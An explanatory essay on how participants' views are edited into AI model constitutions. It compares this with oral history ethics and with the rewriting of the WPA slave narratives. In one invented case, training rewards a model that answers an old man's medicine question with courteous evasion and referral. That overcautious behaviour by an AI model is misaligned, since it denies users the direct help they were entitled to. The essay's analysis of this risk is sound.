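# Representing participants faithfully when public views shape AI systems

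## How public views become rules for an AI model

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, by survey, interview or group deliberation, how an AI system should behave or what it should care about. AI companies and research institutes use it to gather views from outside their staff. The people who answer are the participants, and the company, institute or research team that runs the process and edits the results is the organizer. Some of the answers end up in the rules that shape a model, but they go through several rounds of editing before they affect its behavior, and any round can change what a participant's answer means.

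### Model constitutions

These rules are usually set out in a model constitution, a statement of principles that a company uses to train an AI model and judge its behavior. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, minimally defines a constitution as a description of the values and behavior that its makers intend for an AI system. Carlsmith helped write the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent the Model Spec. A company can give such a document to the model as instructions, but Carlsmith thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. He also warns that the word "constitution" can mislead, since the document may work less like a law than like a guide to raising the model.

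In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used around ten short written principles to teach a model to avoid harm, a task for which earlier methods needed tens of thousands of human ratings. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In each of several rounds, the model criticized its answer in light of a randomly drawn principle, then rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and a model judged which better fitted a principle. The researchers used these judgments to build a preference model, which scores answers, and used its scores as the reward in further training.

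Because so few sentences steer so much training, it matters who writes them. Bai and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had chosen theirs "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Companies still draft and approve these texts, and members of the public, where they take part at all, supply material for them. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone on its staff can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version, with public feedback as one input among several. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls its document the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave and reports asking outside experts for comments.

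### From a remark to a rule

To train a model on public views, an organizer has to recruit participants, ask them for their views, select among the answers, condense those that overlap, rephrase what remains as instructions, adopt the instructions, and train the model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that carried out all seven steps with about a thousand Americans. An invented case shows what can be lost in the process.

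Suppose a woman who looks after her elderly father says about chatbots, "Don't talk down to my dad about his pills. Tell him straight, and if you're not sure, say so and send him to the pharmacist."

Recruitment has already left out the father, who does not fill in online surveys, so his daughter speaks for him. Organizers may also have good reasons to narrow the sample. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. But the people they excluded may still have to deal with chatbots.

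Next the organizer asks for general rules, in the form "The AI should ...". The daughter types, "The AI should not talk down to older people about medicines. It should tell them straight, and if it isn't sure it should say so and send them to a pharmacist." This is her statement, the text a participant supplies before organizers turn it into a rule. It is still close to what she would say aloud, but she has already made the first edit herself by changing her father to "older people" and leaving out whatever made her angry.

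The statement contains several demands, so suppose the organizer splits it to let other participants vote on each one separately. Nearly everyone agrees that the AI should not talk down to older people. "Tell them straight" about medicines divides the voters, some of whom worry about bad advice, and it falls below the cut-off. Selecting rules by broad agreement is appealing because it keeps out those that a large group rejects, but it also tends to keep the uncontroversial part of a remark and drop the part that prompted someone to make it.

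The organizer condenses the statements by merging the surviving piece with "The AI should be polite" and "Treat everyone with respect, whatever their age". The result is "The AI should be respectful to people of all ages." Merging prevents one idea from being counted many times because many people submitted it. Here it also removes the mentions of medicines and condescension, and any sign of how many people raised the issue.

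The training method then requires the rule to be reworded. Huang and colleagues changed "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the same template gives "Choose the response that is most respectful to people of all ages." A rule in this form, as it enters a model constitution, is called a principle. The rewording changes more than the grammar, because the daughter had named a fault to avoid, whereas the principle is used to choose between two answers and may favor the more deferential one.

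Once adopted, the principle joins others that may conflict with it. If the organizer's constitution already contains a principle that favors caution on medical questions, someone has to decide which of the two takes priority or leave that to the model. During training, a model uses the principle to compare pairs of answers. It may well rate a courteous paragraph that avoids the question and urges the old man to consult a professional as the more respectful reply, in which case training will reward the behavior his daughter complained about. Even a well-chosen principle does not guarantee the intended behavior. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec, including that training cannot cover every situation and that models sometimes generalize in ways nobody intended.

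Nobody in this story acted in bad faith, and each step has a defensible reason. What happened is called editorial distortion, a change in meaning, tone or balance that comes from selecting, cutting, merging or rewording what people said. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and reformatting statements in their own process gave them room for choice, which threatened the claim that the principles represent the public's preferences. To limit this, they selected statements by a numerical measure of agreement, had several people merge them independently, and changed wording as little as they could.

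### Words, meaning and the spread of views

Changing the wording as little as possible is one way to be faithful to participants. An organizer can also try to preserve what they meant, or how many of them held each position, including the positions that lost. These aims can conflict even in a tiny group.

Suppose ten people answer whether a chatbot should give direct answers about medicines. Seven are in favor, but four of them add that it should not do so for children. Two are against. The tenth writes, "Sure, let the machine play doctor."

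One organizer quotes a supporter and the tenth person's sarcastic comment word for word, and many readers will count two supporters. Portelli likewise observes in *The Peculiarities of Oral History* that a statement in an interview can have contradictory meanings depending on the speaker's intonation, which a transcript cannot reproduce. A second organizer recognizes the sarcasm and reports seven for and three against. The proportions are right, but the report omits the condition about children, which was essential to what four people meant. A third writes "Give adults direct answers about medicines," which represents those four well and the other three supporters tolerably. But no participant wrote that sentence, and it leaves out the three objectors.

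A report to the public could print the quotations, the tally and the paraphrase side by side. A principle in the usual format is a single instruction, so the spread of views is the hardest of the three to carry into it. Condensing by machine can make the loss worse; *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study with 3,000 contributors, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025)

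 found that summaries written by language models tend to under-represent minority stances.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a different format, which would mark some provisions as contested and print the minority's wording with the same standing as the majority's. In their view, a constitution that resolves disagreement into one settled text has "selected a subset of it and called the selection consensus". They leave it to those who train and deploy a model to decide what it should do with a contested provision. The model might lay out the range of positions, treat the main wording as a default, or hand the question to a human.

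### Accountability

An organizer can edit well without being accountable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In value elicitation, accountability is the organizer's duty to explain its choices to participants, hear their objections and face consequences.

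Explaining choices is the easiest part. Huang and colleagues published their anonymized data and the code they used to build their constitution so that outsiders could criticize their choices. Hearing objections is harder because it requires a forum, and people whom a survey firm recruits one by one do not know each other and have no meeting at which to object. Imposing consequences is harder still when the organizer owns the model.

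Beltoft and colleagues use the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's scale of citizen power, which classes non-binding consultation as tokenism. They want organizers to admit which kind of consultation they are running, though they do not call the non-binding kind illegitimate. They also warn of "participation washing", in which the deciding body collects citizens' arguments and ignores them, and concede that design can hardly prevent it.

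One argument for letting organizers keep the last word is that participants can also act in bad faith. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens who proposed provisions to a committee of 50. When developers had half the seats, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. When developers had three quarters of the seats, it held up no matter how many citizens were hostile. But the simulation assumed that no developer was ever malicious, which a skeptical participant would doubt. The researchers also note that the extra safety reduces citizens' power.

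### What oral history offers, and where it differs

Oral historians interview people, called narrators, about their own experience and record the interviews. According to JMU Libraries' *Oral History*, the recordings are usually transcribed, summarized or indexed and then archived, and other people use excerpts in books, documentaries and exhibitions. Here too, someone speaks, someone else edits, and strangers use the text. The Oral History Association's *OHA Principles and Best Practices* (2025) treats the interview as a collaboration in which narrators shape the result by deciding what is relevant or appropriate to share. Oral historians have argued for decades over who has the right to decide what an interview means, and the historian Michael Frisch contributed the idea of shared authority between narrator and interviewer.

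Portelli holds that transcription inevitably involves "reduction and manipulation", and that even punctuation is a more or less arbitrary addition by the transcriber. The sound archivists' association IASA, in *Transcribing*, calls a transcript a hybrid, neither a genuinely oral record nor truly a written document. Portelli still accepts some editing, arguing that the most literal translation is hardly ever the best and that a faithful one always involves some invention. OpenAI also describes much of the work on its Model Spec as "translation" of existing policy work into simpler and more consistent text. A less comfortable comparison is with Portelli's example of Italian trial records, which contained the judge's version of the testimony, dictated to a clerk in legal jargon. "Choose the response that is most respectful" is likewise an institution's phrasing, which no witness would use unprompted.

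The comparison is weak in one important way, because oral historians publish individuals' accounts, while organizers of value elicitation publish an aggregate, often of anonymous people's views. US research regulation makes a similar distinction. Larson (2025) explains in *Information about IRBs and Oral History* that the federal rules for research on human subjects exclude oral history through a narrow definition of research based on "generalizable knowledge". The exclusion covers work that focuses directly on specific individuals, whereas an organizer who surveys a thousand people wants to know what a population thinks.

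This difference limits what organizers can borrow. The daughter could not pick out her remark in a principle about respect the way a narrator can recognize herself in her transcript. It would also be unfair to give her a veto over the principle, because it also belongs to the people whose statements the organizer merged with hers. Anonymity protects participants, but it can leave the organizer with no way to reach them. In participant review, people see the edited text and can correct or reject it before anyone uses it. That process therefore needs another form when the text represents many people.

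Five questions apply to both fields all the same:

1. Who framed the question? The daughter began to edit herself as soon as the form asked for a general rule.
2. What did the organizer cut, and which people made the cuts? A published list of principles does not reveal what fell below the cut-off.
3. Did participants see the edited text while it could still change?
4. Can an outsider trace a rule back to the statements and votes behind it? Without this traceability, neither a participant nor a critic can tell a fair summary from an invention.
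5. Who could change or refuse the result? If only the organizer could, participants were advisers, whatever the organizer called them.

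## A grandmother's objection and the idea of shared authority

An organizer who shows people the edited text while it can still change will get objections, some of which have little to do with accuracy. In *That's Not What I Said*, the folklorist Katherine Borland (1991) describes one such objection. She taped one of her grandmother's stories and interpreted it in a paper for a graduate class, and her grandmother sent her a long typed letter of protest.

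### A day at the races

In August 1944 Beatrice Hanson, then 35, went with her father to the harness races in Bangor, Maine, where horses pulled their drivers in two-wheeled carriages. The same horses raced each other three times in an afternoon. Beatrice happened to sit behind the lawyer who had handled her divorce, whom she hated, and his son, the county attorney. Her father and the two lawyers favored Black Lash, which was known for its speed. Beatrice studied the horses as they paced in front of the grandstand and chose an unknown called Lyn Star.

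Her father announced that she would lose her money. She bet two dollars, and Lyn Star won by a nose. She wanted to bet six on the second heat, and when her father refused to take the money to the betting office, the younger lawyer took it. Lyn Star tied with Black Lash. Before the third heat her father told everyone within earshot that she was a fool. She bet ten dollars, and Lyn Star won by half a length. Beatrice threw her pocketbook, her gloves and her score book in three directions and shouted, "You see what know-it-all said! That's my father!"

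Beatrice's telling of the story, taped in December 1986, lasted twenty-five minutes. She began by carefully explaining how to pick a horse, and said that on that afternoon she had found a perfect pairing of horse and driver. Few women in her community knew much about horses, but she had learned by going with her father in the mornings to watch his horses being exercised. She framed the story as one about being a good judge.

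Borland interpreted the story as a woman's struggle for autonomy in a hostile male environment, using details that are all in the story. Women could sit in the grandstand, but nobody expected them to evaluate the horses. Racing people called a two-dollar bet a "lady's bet", and Beatrice bet two dollars, then six, then ten. At the end she flung away her gloves and pocketbook, which Borland took as throwing off a limiting idea of femininity. Borland also connected the race with Beatrice's divorce, which had scandalized her community. In both cases Beatrice had trusted her own judgment against strong opposition.

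### The letter and what Borland did with it

Beatrice answered in January 1988 with thirteen or fourteen typed pages (Borland has given both figures). She wrote that she was not a feminist and that the "female struggle" had never bothered her. She objected that the story had been distorted by reading into it what Borland wished to find: "The story is no longer MY story at all."

The portrait of her father also upset Beatrice. Borland had treated him as a character who stood for repressive male authority, but to Beatrice he was one of the few people who had supported her after a disastrous first marriage. Neither woman disputed what Beatrice had said on tape, but they disagreed about whether the story was a symbolic construction or an account of real people, and so about what anyone could fairly conclude from it.

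Exact quotation did not satisfy Beatrice either. She disliked the transcript, though she did not accuse Borland of getting it wrong. In a later chapter, which Shopes (2018) introduces in *Reflections on women's words*, Borland returned to the letter and reported that a third of Beatrice's criticism concerned the transcript. Beatrice thought it lacked suspense and flavor. If these were exactly her words, she wrote, "I don't see how it even made sense to you."

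Borland stood by her reading. She thought Beatrice was equating a story's meaning with what its author intended. In Borland's view, a story becomes a story only in the mind of a listener, and listeners of different generations will interpret it differently. She also had some evidence for her reading, since Beatrice had written to her husband two days after the races that her father and the lawyers "were acting very male."

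Borland regretted the order in which she had worked. She thought she should have played Beatrice the tape in a second session and asked what the story meant to her. She could also have discussed her ideas with Beatrice before writing them up, and explained the academic theory, some of which Beatrice had found incomprehensible. She did not think a narrator has to approve an interpretation. She and Beatrice agreed to include a long extract from the letter in the essay so that readers could judge for themselves.

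In July 1989 the two of them went through the paper paragraph by paragraph. Beatrice now conceded that much of it was "very true", though she had never thought of the events that way. She said that if a feminist was someone who believed a woman has the right to live as she wants, whatever society says, then she guessed she was one.

Borland's view changed too. By 2018 she thought she had completely overlooked the possibility that, for Beatrice, the race represented her happy second marriage rather than her failed first one. An earlier written version of the story pointed to this reading. In a later chapter, Borland recommends that researchers replace the confident "I understand you" with the question "Do we understand each other?", which keeps the conversation going and does not require agreement.

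Printing the objection was a generous solution, but a published dissent is still edited, and Borland chose which part of the letter to print. The 1991 essay leaves out the complaint about the transcript and a remark on the letter's first page, where Beatrice granted that interpretation can give a work meanings its author never considered. That remark would have helped Borland's case, so omitting it doesn't look self-serving.

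### Shared authority as a fact about interviews

Beatrice had asked, in effect, who controls a story once someone else has written about it. Michael Frisch's 1990 essay collection *A Shared Authority* bears on that question. In *From "A Shared Authority" to "A Shared AI-thority"*, Frisch (2025) says that "we don't really have authority to share, or give away." He is correcting a common reading of the 1990 title as an appeal to museums and universities to hand over some of their power.

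His argument starts from the "author" in "authority". If authority over an account comes from authoring it, then an interview has two authors. The narrator lived the life in question, but describes it in response to the interviewer's questions, sometimes resisting or ignoring them. Both therefore have authority over the account, whether or not anyone has granted it to them, and the historian's job is to recognize this and carry it into the interpretation.

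Frisch aimed this partly at people who were too enthusiastic about oral history. He first encountered the field when he reviewed *Hard Times*, Studs Terkel's collection of interviews about the Great Depression. The cover blurbs advertised it as real history, direct from the people, but Frisch was impressed by Terkel's part in the conversations, his attentive listening and engaged questioning. Linda Shopes and Amy Starecheski recall in the National Council on Public History's *Disrupting authority* that some practitioners of the time believed a first-person account needed no critical input from a historian. They stress that Frisch wanted historians to share authority with narrators while keeping their own.

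This explains why Beatrice was entitled to object. She was a co-author of the recording, so her letter was more than a reader's complaint. But Frisch's claim is about the interview, and Borland wrote the essay alone. Joint authorship of a recording does not settle who decides what happens to it afterwards.

### Sharing authority as a practice

Later writers tried to fill that gap by writing about "sharing" authority instead of "shared" authority. Shopes and Starecheski describe sharing authority as a collaboration between historians and communities that runs from a project's first plan to its final products, and they say it has become something of an ethical imperative in public history. The *Oral History Review* devoted a special issue to the idea in 2003. One contributor, Alicia Rouverol, who had worked in a correctional setting, defines collaborative oral history as engaging interviewees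 in analyzing the interviews, in creating what results from them, or in both. The Spectrum Initiative Longitudinal Study's *Selected Quotations* reproduces the passage.

"Shared authority" is easy to confuse with "sharing authority." The glossary in the Oral History Association's *Share Authority* states that shared authority "removes the hierarchy commonly practiced within cultural institutions," which Frisch never claimed. In his sense, every interview has shared authority, even one that a museum cuts heavily without telling the narrator. Sharing authority is something people do, and they can do it badly or not at all. An institution that confuses the two can take credit for a collaboration when it only held a conversation.

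In his own practice, Frisch relies mainly on editing that other people can check. He argues that any work with interviews eventually requires "informed and accountable editorial judgments". One chapter of *A Shared Authority* sets an interview with a Buffalo steelworker beside the edited version, so that readers can judge Frisch's choices.

He and his colleagues have since gone further in interviews with the first residents of Pontchartrain Park, a Black community built in New Orleans in the 1950s. They kept a corrected transcript of each interview and made a digest of 25 to 40% of its length. They also worked with the project to select shorter thematic passages, which they left in the speaker's own words. Each text has a single speaker, and every version can be traced to the recording through time codes. Frisch maintains that the digests lose no content or theme, which is a strong claim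 when they cut at least 60% of the transcript, but a skeptical resident can follow the link and listen.

### Objections to giving narrators a say

A narrator who can strike out passages may strike out the ones that matter most. A former Ku Klux Klan member with the final edit of her transcript, for instance, might cut the passages that reflect badly on her. Kathleen Blee has studied women who once belonged to the Klan and to neo-Nazi groups. As Shopes summarizes her position, such interviews demand critical distance as well as the empathy that feminist oral historians usually bring.

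Narrators who review their interviews have options besides deletion, which partly answers the objection. They can close a passage for some years or add a correction beside the original words. Certain people would also never speak on tape without some protection. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Doing oral history slow work*, a historian describes interviewing people who provided abortion care in Colombia when it was illegal. They no longer face prosecution, but some still worry about what would happen if their names and strategies came out. A historian who refused them any control might get a more complete record of fewer people. Deletion still loses part of the record, but a project could at least note that a passage is missing and who removed it, so that later readers can allow for the gap.

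The scholar also needs freedom to disagree. *Bet you think this song is about you* (Josselson, 2011) distinguishes the authority of experience, a participant's understanding of her own life, from the authority of expertise, the researcher's analysis of it. If the first could always overrule the second, nobody could publish a finding about prejudice or self-deception that the interviewee rejected. Borland's answer was to let the narrator state her objections but not veto the interpretation. This protects the scholar well enough, but it protects the narrator less, because she has to make her case in a text the scholar controls.

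Collaboration is also slow. Shopes wrote in the 2003 issue that it is "personally and intellectually demanding" and takes courage, a tolerance for uncertainty and a willingness to depart from established protocols. In Borland's case, two and a half years passed between the taping of a single story and the conversation in which she and Beatrice settled most of their differences. Yet Beatrice was close to an ideal reviewer, a former English teacher who loved working with her granddaughter. Rouverol responds that people most need to return to dialogue when they want to give up on collaborating. That is good advice for two people who have fallen out but does not help much with a thousand participants, and the AI researchers who have asked participants to check their wording have needed quicker methods.

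The most troubling objection is that friendly talk about sharing can hide who holds the power. Daphne Patai raised it in the same 1991 volume as Borland's essay, drawing on her interviews with women in poorer countries. According to Shopes, Patai doubted that informed consent and "returning the research" could do much after the researcher went home. She thought that interviewers' warmth raised expectations among narrators that nobody would meet, and she called the supposed solidarity between women a "fraud". She offered no remedy, because the inequality was larger than any research project, and concluded that researchers can only carry on as best they can.

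Shopes finds shrewd warnings in a later, sharper chapter by Patai but thinks it overreaches. As a counterexample, Shopes points to Rina Benmayor's classes at a public university in California, where students, many of them the children of Mexican migrants, made digital stories about their lives. She thinks these classes show that a carefully developed practice can empower people without exploiting them. The counterexample is fair, but the students were telling their own stories, so much of Beatrice's problem didn't arise.

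In *Is Sharing Authority a Cop Out?*, Rizzo argues that sharing authority can do harm when historians do not add expertise and critical thinking. Her example is *Baltimore Voices*, an early 1980s play whose creators worked from verbatim interview transcripts and cared a great deal about involving the narrators. In her analysis, the play still treated a white point of view as the natural one and subordinated Black people. Deferring to the narrators' words did not relieve the creators of responsibility, because they still had to decide whose words to use and how to arrange them. Shopes and Starecheski also ask whether historians sometimes need to exercise the authority of their knowledge instead of sharing it.

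Frisch's original, descriptive sense is more useful against this danger than the aspirational one because it leads people to ask mundane questions about who did the asking, the cutting and the approving, without inviting them to announce that power has been shared.

### What professional guidance asks

The main American rules are in the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), reissued in 2025, and its companion, *Oral History Best Practices* (2018). Under these rules, the interviewer explains the project's goals and risks and documents the narrator's informed consent before recording begins. The interviewer should also tell narrators that once an interview is accessible, anyone may use it in any number of ways. Throughout, oral historians should take care "not to make promises that they cannot keep."

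The ethics statement "strongly recommends" that narrators have the chance after the interview to review the recording or transcript and approve it for release. They may delete or redact portions, correct mistakes, add clarifications, keep the interview closed until a set date, or decline to release it at all. These choices have some legal force, because the association regards the narrator as the original recording's copyright holder and says that nobody should publish the interview without the narrator's formal authorization. However, the best practices warn archives to make clear that a subpoena or an open-records request may make some restrictions unenforceable.

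The association also wants the full interview preserved. Oral historians should find a suitable library or archive during their initial preparation, and later users should cite where the full oral history is held. According to the ethics statement, researchers should be able to consult the full account because excerpts may lack important context. Depositing the interview therefore lets others check how anyone later quotes from it, including the person who recorded it.

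Under these rules, Beatrice could have kept the tape out of the archive, but she probably could not have stopped the essay. The association writes that the core of the process "concludes once the narrator has approved the interview", and she objected to what came next. For that later stage, the statement has two provisions that can conflict. Analyses should "remain true to the words and meanings offered by the narrator", yet users may reach conclusions that diverge from the narrator's if they cite their evidence properly. Borland and Beatrice disagreed about where one ends and the other begins, and the statement does not specify who decides. Borland did more than the guidance now requires by inviting Beatrice to respond to the interpretation itself.

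The best practices also remind interviewers that narrators belong to communities, some of which have a complicated history with researchers, and suggest community advisory boards and events for sharing findings. The Oral History Association's *Guidelines for Social Justice Oral History Work* came from a task force that the association's council commissioned in 2019. They draw on the experience of practitioners who work with vulnerable communities and had come to question the association's standard practices. An advisory board is probably the easiest of these measures to use in a project that merges many people's views, because participants don't need to recognize their own sentences for it to work.

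### Guidance on AI tools

Neither the ethics statement nor the best practices mentions AI, even in the versions reissued in 2025. The association has taken up the subject mostly through discussion. It held a virtual symposium on AI in 2024, according to the Oral History Association's *May 2026 OHA Newsletter* (2026), and its journal ran a special section in spring 2026. The Oral History Association's *The OHA Public Programming Committee Presents, Lunch & Learn* (2026) announces a July 2026 session on AI transcription, covering privacy, informed consent and intellectual property.

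Consent puts the most strain on the existing rules. As the University of Pittsburgh post points out, a historian who uploads a recording to a transcription service can no longer promise that nobody else will have access to it. The author considers this reason enough to transcribe some interviews by hand. Douglas Boyd, who directs the oral history center at the University of Kentucky Libraries, has tried to solve part of the problem with his SpeakEZ software. According to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026), he designed it as a closed system so that no interview contents go into machine learning. The association's general rule about promises doesn't need to change, but an interviewer now has to know what a software supplier does with the files before explaining the risks to a narrator.

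Frisch welcomes automatic transcription because it saves a huge amount of labor. He says a first pass can be up to 90% accurate, but insists that people have to do the rest. He considers AI "deeply problematic" when it replaces attentive listening. In one interview he describes, a man talked about his decades unloading grain on the Buffalo waterfront while his wife kept interrupting with teasing remarks and different recollections. The software started a new paragraph at every interjection and produced some 130 almost unreadable pages. Human editors reduced the transcript to 40 pages without deleting anything.

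Wrong words are harder to spot than bad paragraphing. According to the association's July session, AI handles some material poorly, including dialects and older recordings, so a project that skips the human check will misquote some narrators more often than others.

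## How the interviews with former slaves were rewritten

Beatrice Hanson could object to her granddaughter's essay because she had read it. The US Federal Writers' Project made no provision for the former slaves it interviewed to read what was written about them. Its instructions asked interviewers to make a second visit, but only to collect more memories.

The project belonged to the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed Americans during the Depression. Between 1936 and 1938 it gathered more than 2,300 first-person accounts of slavery, by Norman Yetman's count. Each account passed through several offices. Some of those offices kept their papers, so historians can see some of the changes editors made.

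### From the interview to the archive

An interviewer, usually white and untrained, visited a former slave, took notes by hand and wrote them up afterwards. Staff at the state office read the account and sometimes revised it before sending a typed copy to Washington. John Lomax, the project's folklore adviser, read the manuscripts there and commented on some of them in pencil.

The national office closed in 1939, and a unit sponsored by the Library of Congress arranged the manuscripts in seventeen volumes, one for each state. In his introduction to the Federal Writers' Project's *Slave Narratives* (1941), the unit's chief editor, Benjamin Botkin, listed what it had left out: most of the interviews with people born too late to remember much about slavery, some fragments, the supplementary documents and a group of Tennessee interviews that looked plagiarized. He added that all the editing had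 taken place earlier, in the states or in Washington. Readers therefore knew what his unit had removed, but had almost no way of knowing what anyone had removed before that, because the volumes included two drafts of the same interview in only a few cases.

### What the Washington office asked for

The rules were good on paper. In his questionnaire of April 22, 1937, Lomax told interviewers that the project took no sides and that they "should not censor any material collected, regardless of its nature." If people talked freely, interviewers were to let them say what they pleased. The twenty groups of questions covered food, clothing, punishments, slave sales, possums, ghosts and favorite spirituals.

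Some questions contained assumptions, such as "Did the white folks help you to learn to read and write?" Lizzie Williams of Mississippi told her interviewer about a woman named Nancy who could do both. When Nancy's master found out, he whipped her and burned her all over with hot irons. Ken Lawrence later published Williams's narrative in the magazine Southern Exposure.

By July the project's director, Henry Alsberg, had read enough to complain that many interviewers "simply sprung routine questions out of context, and received routine answers." He sent out new questions about land, voting, the Ku Klux Klan and slave uprisings. He also asked interviewers to take the greatest care not to influence anyone's point of view. Yet under the same heading he told them that if a former slave gave only one side, they should suggest there were "other circumstances". An interviewer who believed slavery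 had been benign could take that as permission to argue.

The advice on dialect was even harder to follow because it was contradictory. On April 14 the Washington office sent out Lomax's list of spellings to avoid, which included "wuz" for "was" and "daid" for "dead". Eight days later it sent out a model interview that used both. The interview began, "Dey says I wuz jes fo' years ole when de war wuz over."

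Sterling Brown, the project's Editor on Negro Affairs, tried to settle the matter in June by recommending that "truth to idiom be paramount, and exact truth to pronunciation secondary." He wanted interviewers to keep phrases like "piddled in de fields" but stop spelling out accents letter by letter. He objected when they attributed their own prose to the people they interviewed, as when a former slave supposedly spoke of "inflicting wounds from which he never fully recovered". He also wanted interviewers to leave racial slurs out of their own commentary but keep them where the speaker had used them.

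The Library of Congress' *A Note on the Language of the Narratives* credits the sentence about idiom to Lomax. The project's own files list it as Brown's, so anyone who consults them can correct the mistake.

### What the state copies contained

The historian George Rawick began republishing the narratives in the early 1970s from the Library of Congress microfilm, which held only 174 pages from Mississippi. On a trip to the state, he told campus audiences that there must be more, and state archives staff searched and found nearly 2,000 more pages. Some were alternative versions of the same narrative, so readers could finally compare them.

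Lawrence compared the two copies of an interview with a man named Pet Franks. They are similar, but the Mississippi copy has two stories that are missing from the Washington copy. In the first, a man knocks at the family's door on a freezing night, barefoot and barely clothed. Franks's mother tends him, but two of his toes drop off as they thaw. The mistress cries when she sees him, and the master drives off to confront the man's owner, but the man dies. In the second, Franks is riding home during the Civil War when he hears a bell and thinks it belongs to a stray cow. He finds a man with his hands locked in an iron halter above his head and the bell strung between them. The man's master had nailed his hands and feet to a board for two days after hearing that the man would be glad if the Union won.

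The Mississippi copy reads "you could see de nail holes too." At the same point the Washington copy has nothing.

Lawrence does not say who made the cut, and one pair of copies can't establish a motive, since editors also cut for length. But the cut included the first story, which shows Franks's own master and mistress in a good light, so whoever made it was apparently willing to lose a favorable account of slaveholders in order to remove the story of a cruel one.

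The Texas interviews make an innocent explanation less likely. Rawick compared early versions with those that reached Washington and published the results in supplements to his series. According to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, most of the deleted material had violated white ideas about proper race relations and racial etiquette.

In a blunter memo in the Mississippi files, an editor wrote that the story of a Black uprising "should give more testimony in favor of the white men," so that no Yankee reader would find an excuse to complain. The memo was about a collection of folk tales by a Mississippi writer, so it is evidence of attitudes in the office, but not of what happened to any interview with a former slave.

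Editors also added dialect. Lawrence found narratives with more of it in the later version than in the earlier one, apparently to suit someone's idea of Uncle Remus, the Black storyteller invented by the white author Joel Chandler Harris. One interviewer complained in a note that "my darkies" did not say things according to "Washington's idee". Lawrence points out that a book on the history of Black English relied heavily on a published selection of the narratives. Its author may therefore have been studying spellings that some editors had introduced.

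### Susan Hamlin's two accounts

Even a perfect archive of drafts would have preserved only what the interviewers wrote down. Two interviewers in Charleston, South Carolina, visited the same woman at 17 Henrietta Street. Jessie Butler, who was white, recorded her as Susan Hamlin, aged 104, while Augustus Ladson, who was Black, recorded her as Susan Hamilton, aged 101.

Both accounts are in the South Carolina volume, which Project Gutenberg has put online, and they agree on many details. Her owner, a Mr. Fuller, was a bank president. The family lived on St. Philip Street, in a house with a cistern, and went to Aiken during the war. Fuller hired her out for seven dollars a month and kept the money. The accounts differ greatly on other matters.

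| Subject | What she told Butler | What she told Ladson |
|---|---|---|
| Life in Fuller's household | Fuller was "a good man to his people" and made sure that she had shoes in cold weather. | The laundress, Clory, threw her mistress out of the door and got the worst beating the speaker ever saw. |
| Sale of families | Some masters sold babies while the mother was away. Fuller sold nobody. | People screamed day and night as relatives vanished. Fuller never wanted to sell. |
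| Childbirth | Owners fed mothers and looked after them, because a worker who couldn't work cost money. | Women gave birth at eight in the morning and had to be back at work by twelve. |
| Why whites enslaved Africans | God put Black people under whites to learn religion. | Whites failed to enslave the Indians and went to Africa instead. |
| Her father | She did not mention him. | He whipped his master in return for a whipping, then escaped to the North. |

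Butler explained part of the difference herself. Hamlin took her for someone from the welfare office, which had helped her until it closed, and Butler wrote, "I did not correct this impression." Hamlin mentioned that she could not find out whether the office would reopen, so she had a practical reason to be agreeable. Butler also asked leading questions. When Hamlin said that Fuller had taken her wages, Butler asked, "Don't you think that was fair?" The notes in *Interview with Ex-Slave* on History Matters, a website for history teachers, describe the whole account as a mild picture of slavery "designed not to offend."

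In History Matters' *Who Is the Interviewer?*, Shopes uses the two interviews to show that narrators size up any interviewer and decide what they can, must and should not tell that person. So even if Hamlin was being polite to Butler, she didn't necessarily tell Ladson the truth. Ladson left all of his questions out of the text reprinted in History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, so nobody can tell whether he led her too. Hamlin complained to Butler about a man "from de Government" who had come a month earlier, kept asking whether white people had done this or that, and paid her a dime. If the man was Ladson, his questions may have led her in the opposite direction from Butler's. Both accounts could also be true, since a woman of Hamlin's age could well have remembered both the shoes and Clory's beating.

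The two accounts also differ on a smaller point, the woman's maiden name, but they may not conflict. Butler ended hers with a note insisting that the name was Calder, not Collins. Ladson had written that the woman's father was really named Adam Collins but used his master's name. If the master was called Calder, both interviewers were right.

Others had stronger reasons than Hamlin's to be tactful. Eli Harrison, aged 87, told his interviewer, W. W. Dixon, that he had belonged to the family of Dixon's stepmother. Harrison had sought Dixon out because he wanted a pension, and the relief office would accept Dixon's sworn statement of Harrison's age. Complaining to Dixon about the family would have been reckless.

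The historian Paul Escott looked for the same effect across the whole collection, together with earlier interviews by researchers at Fisk University. The Library of Congress reports that 72% of people interviewed by whites rated their food under slavery as good, compared with 46% of those interviewed by Black interviewers. Only 26% of those interviewed by whites expressed unfavorable opinions of their former masters, compared with 39% of those interviewed by Black interviewers. Interviewers were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people they met. The effect also varied by topic. Herman Lantz studied how former slaves described their families and found no sign that the interviewer's race changed the overall picture.

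### What is lost between speech and page

Even an honest interviewer who wrote down every word would have changed what Hamlin said. The British historian Raphael Samuel explained how in "Perils of the Transcript" (1972), reprinted in the Oral History Society's *The Voice of History* (2019). Writers cut pauses and repetitions to make a text readable, which alone can upset the balance of what someone said. They then force the speech into sentences and paragraphs. Few people say everything about a subject at once, so writers rearrange passages to make them follow, and the worst offenders join the pieces with their own words. Samuel wanted historians to stop imposing their own order on speech and to archive the recordings.

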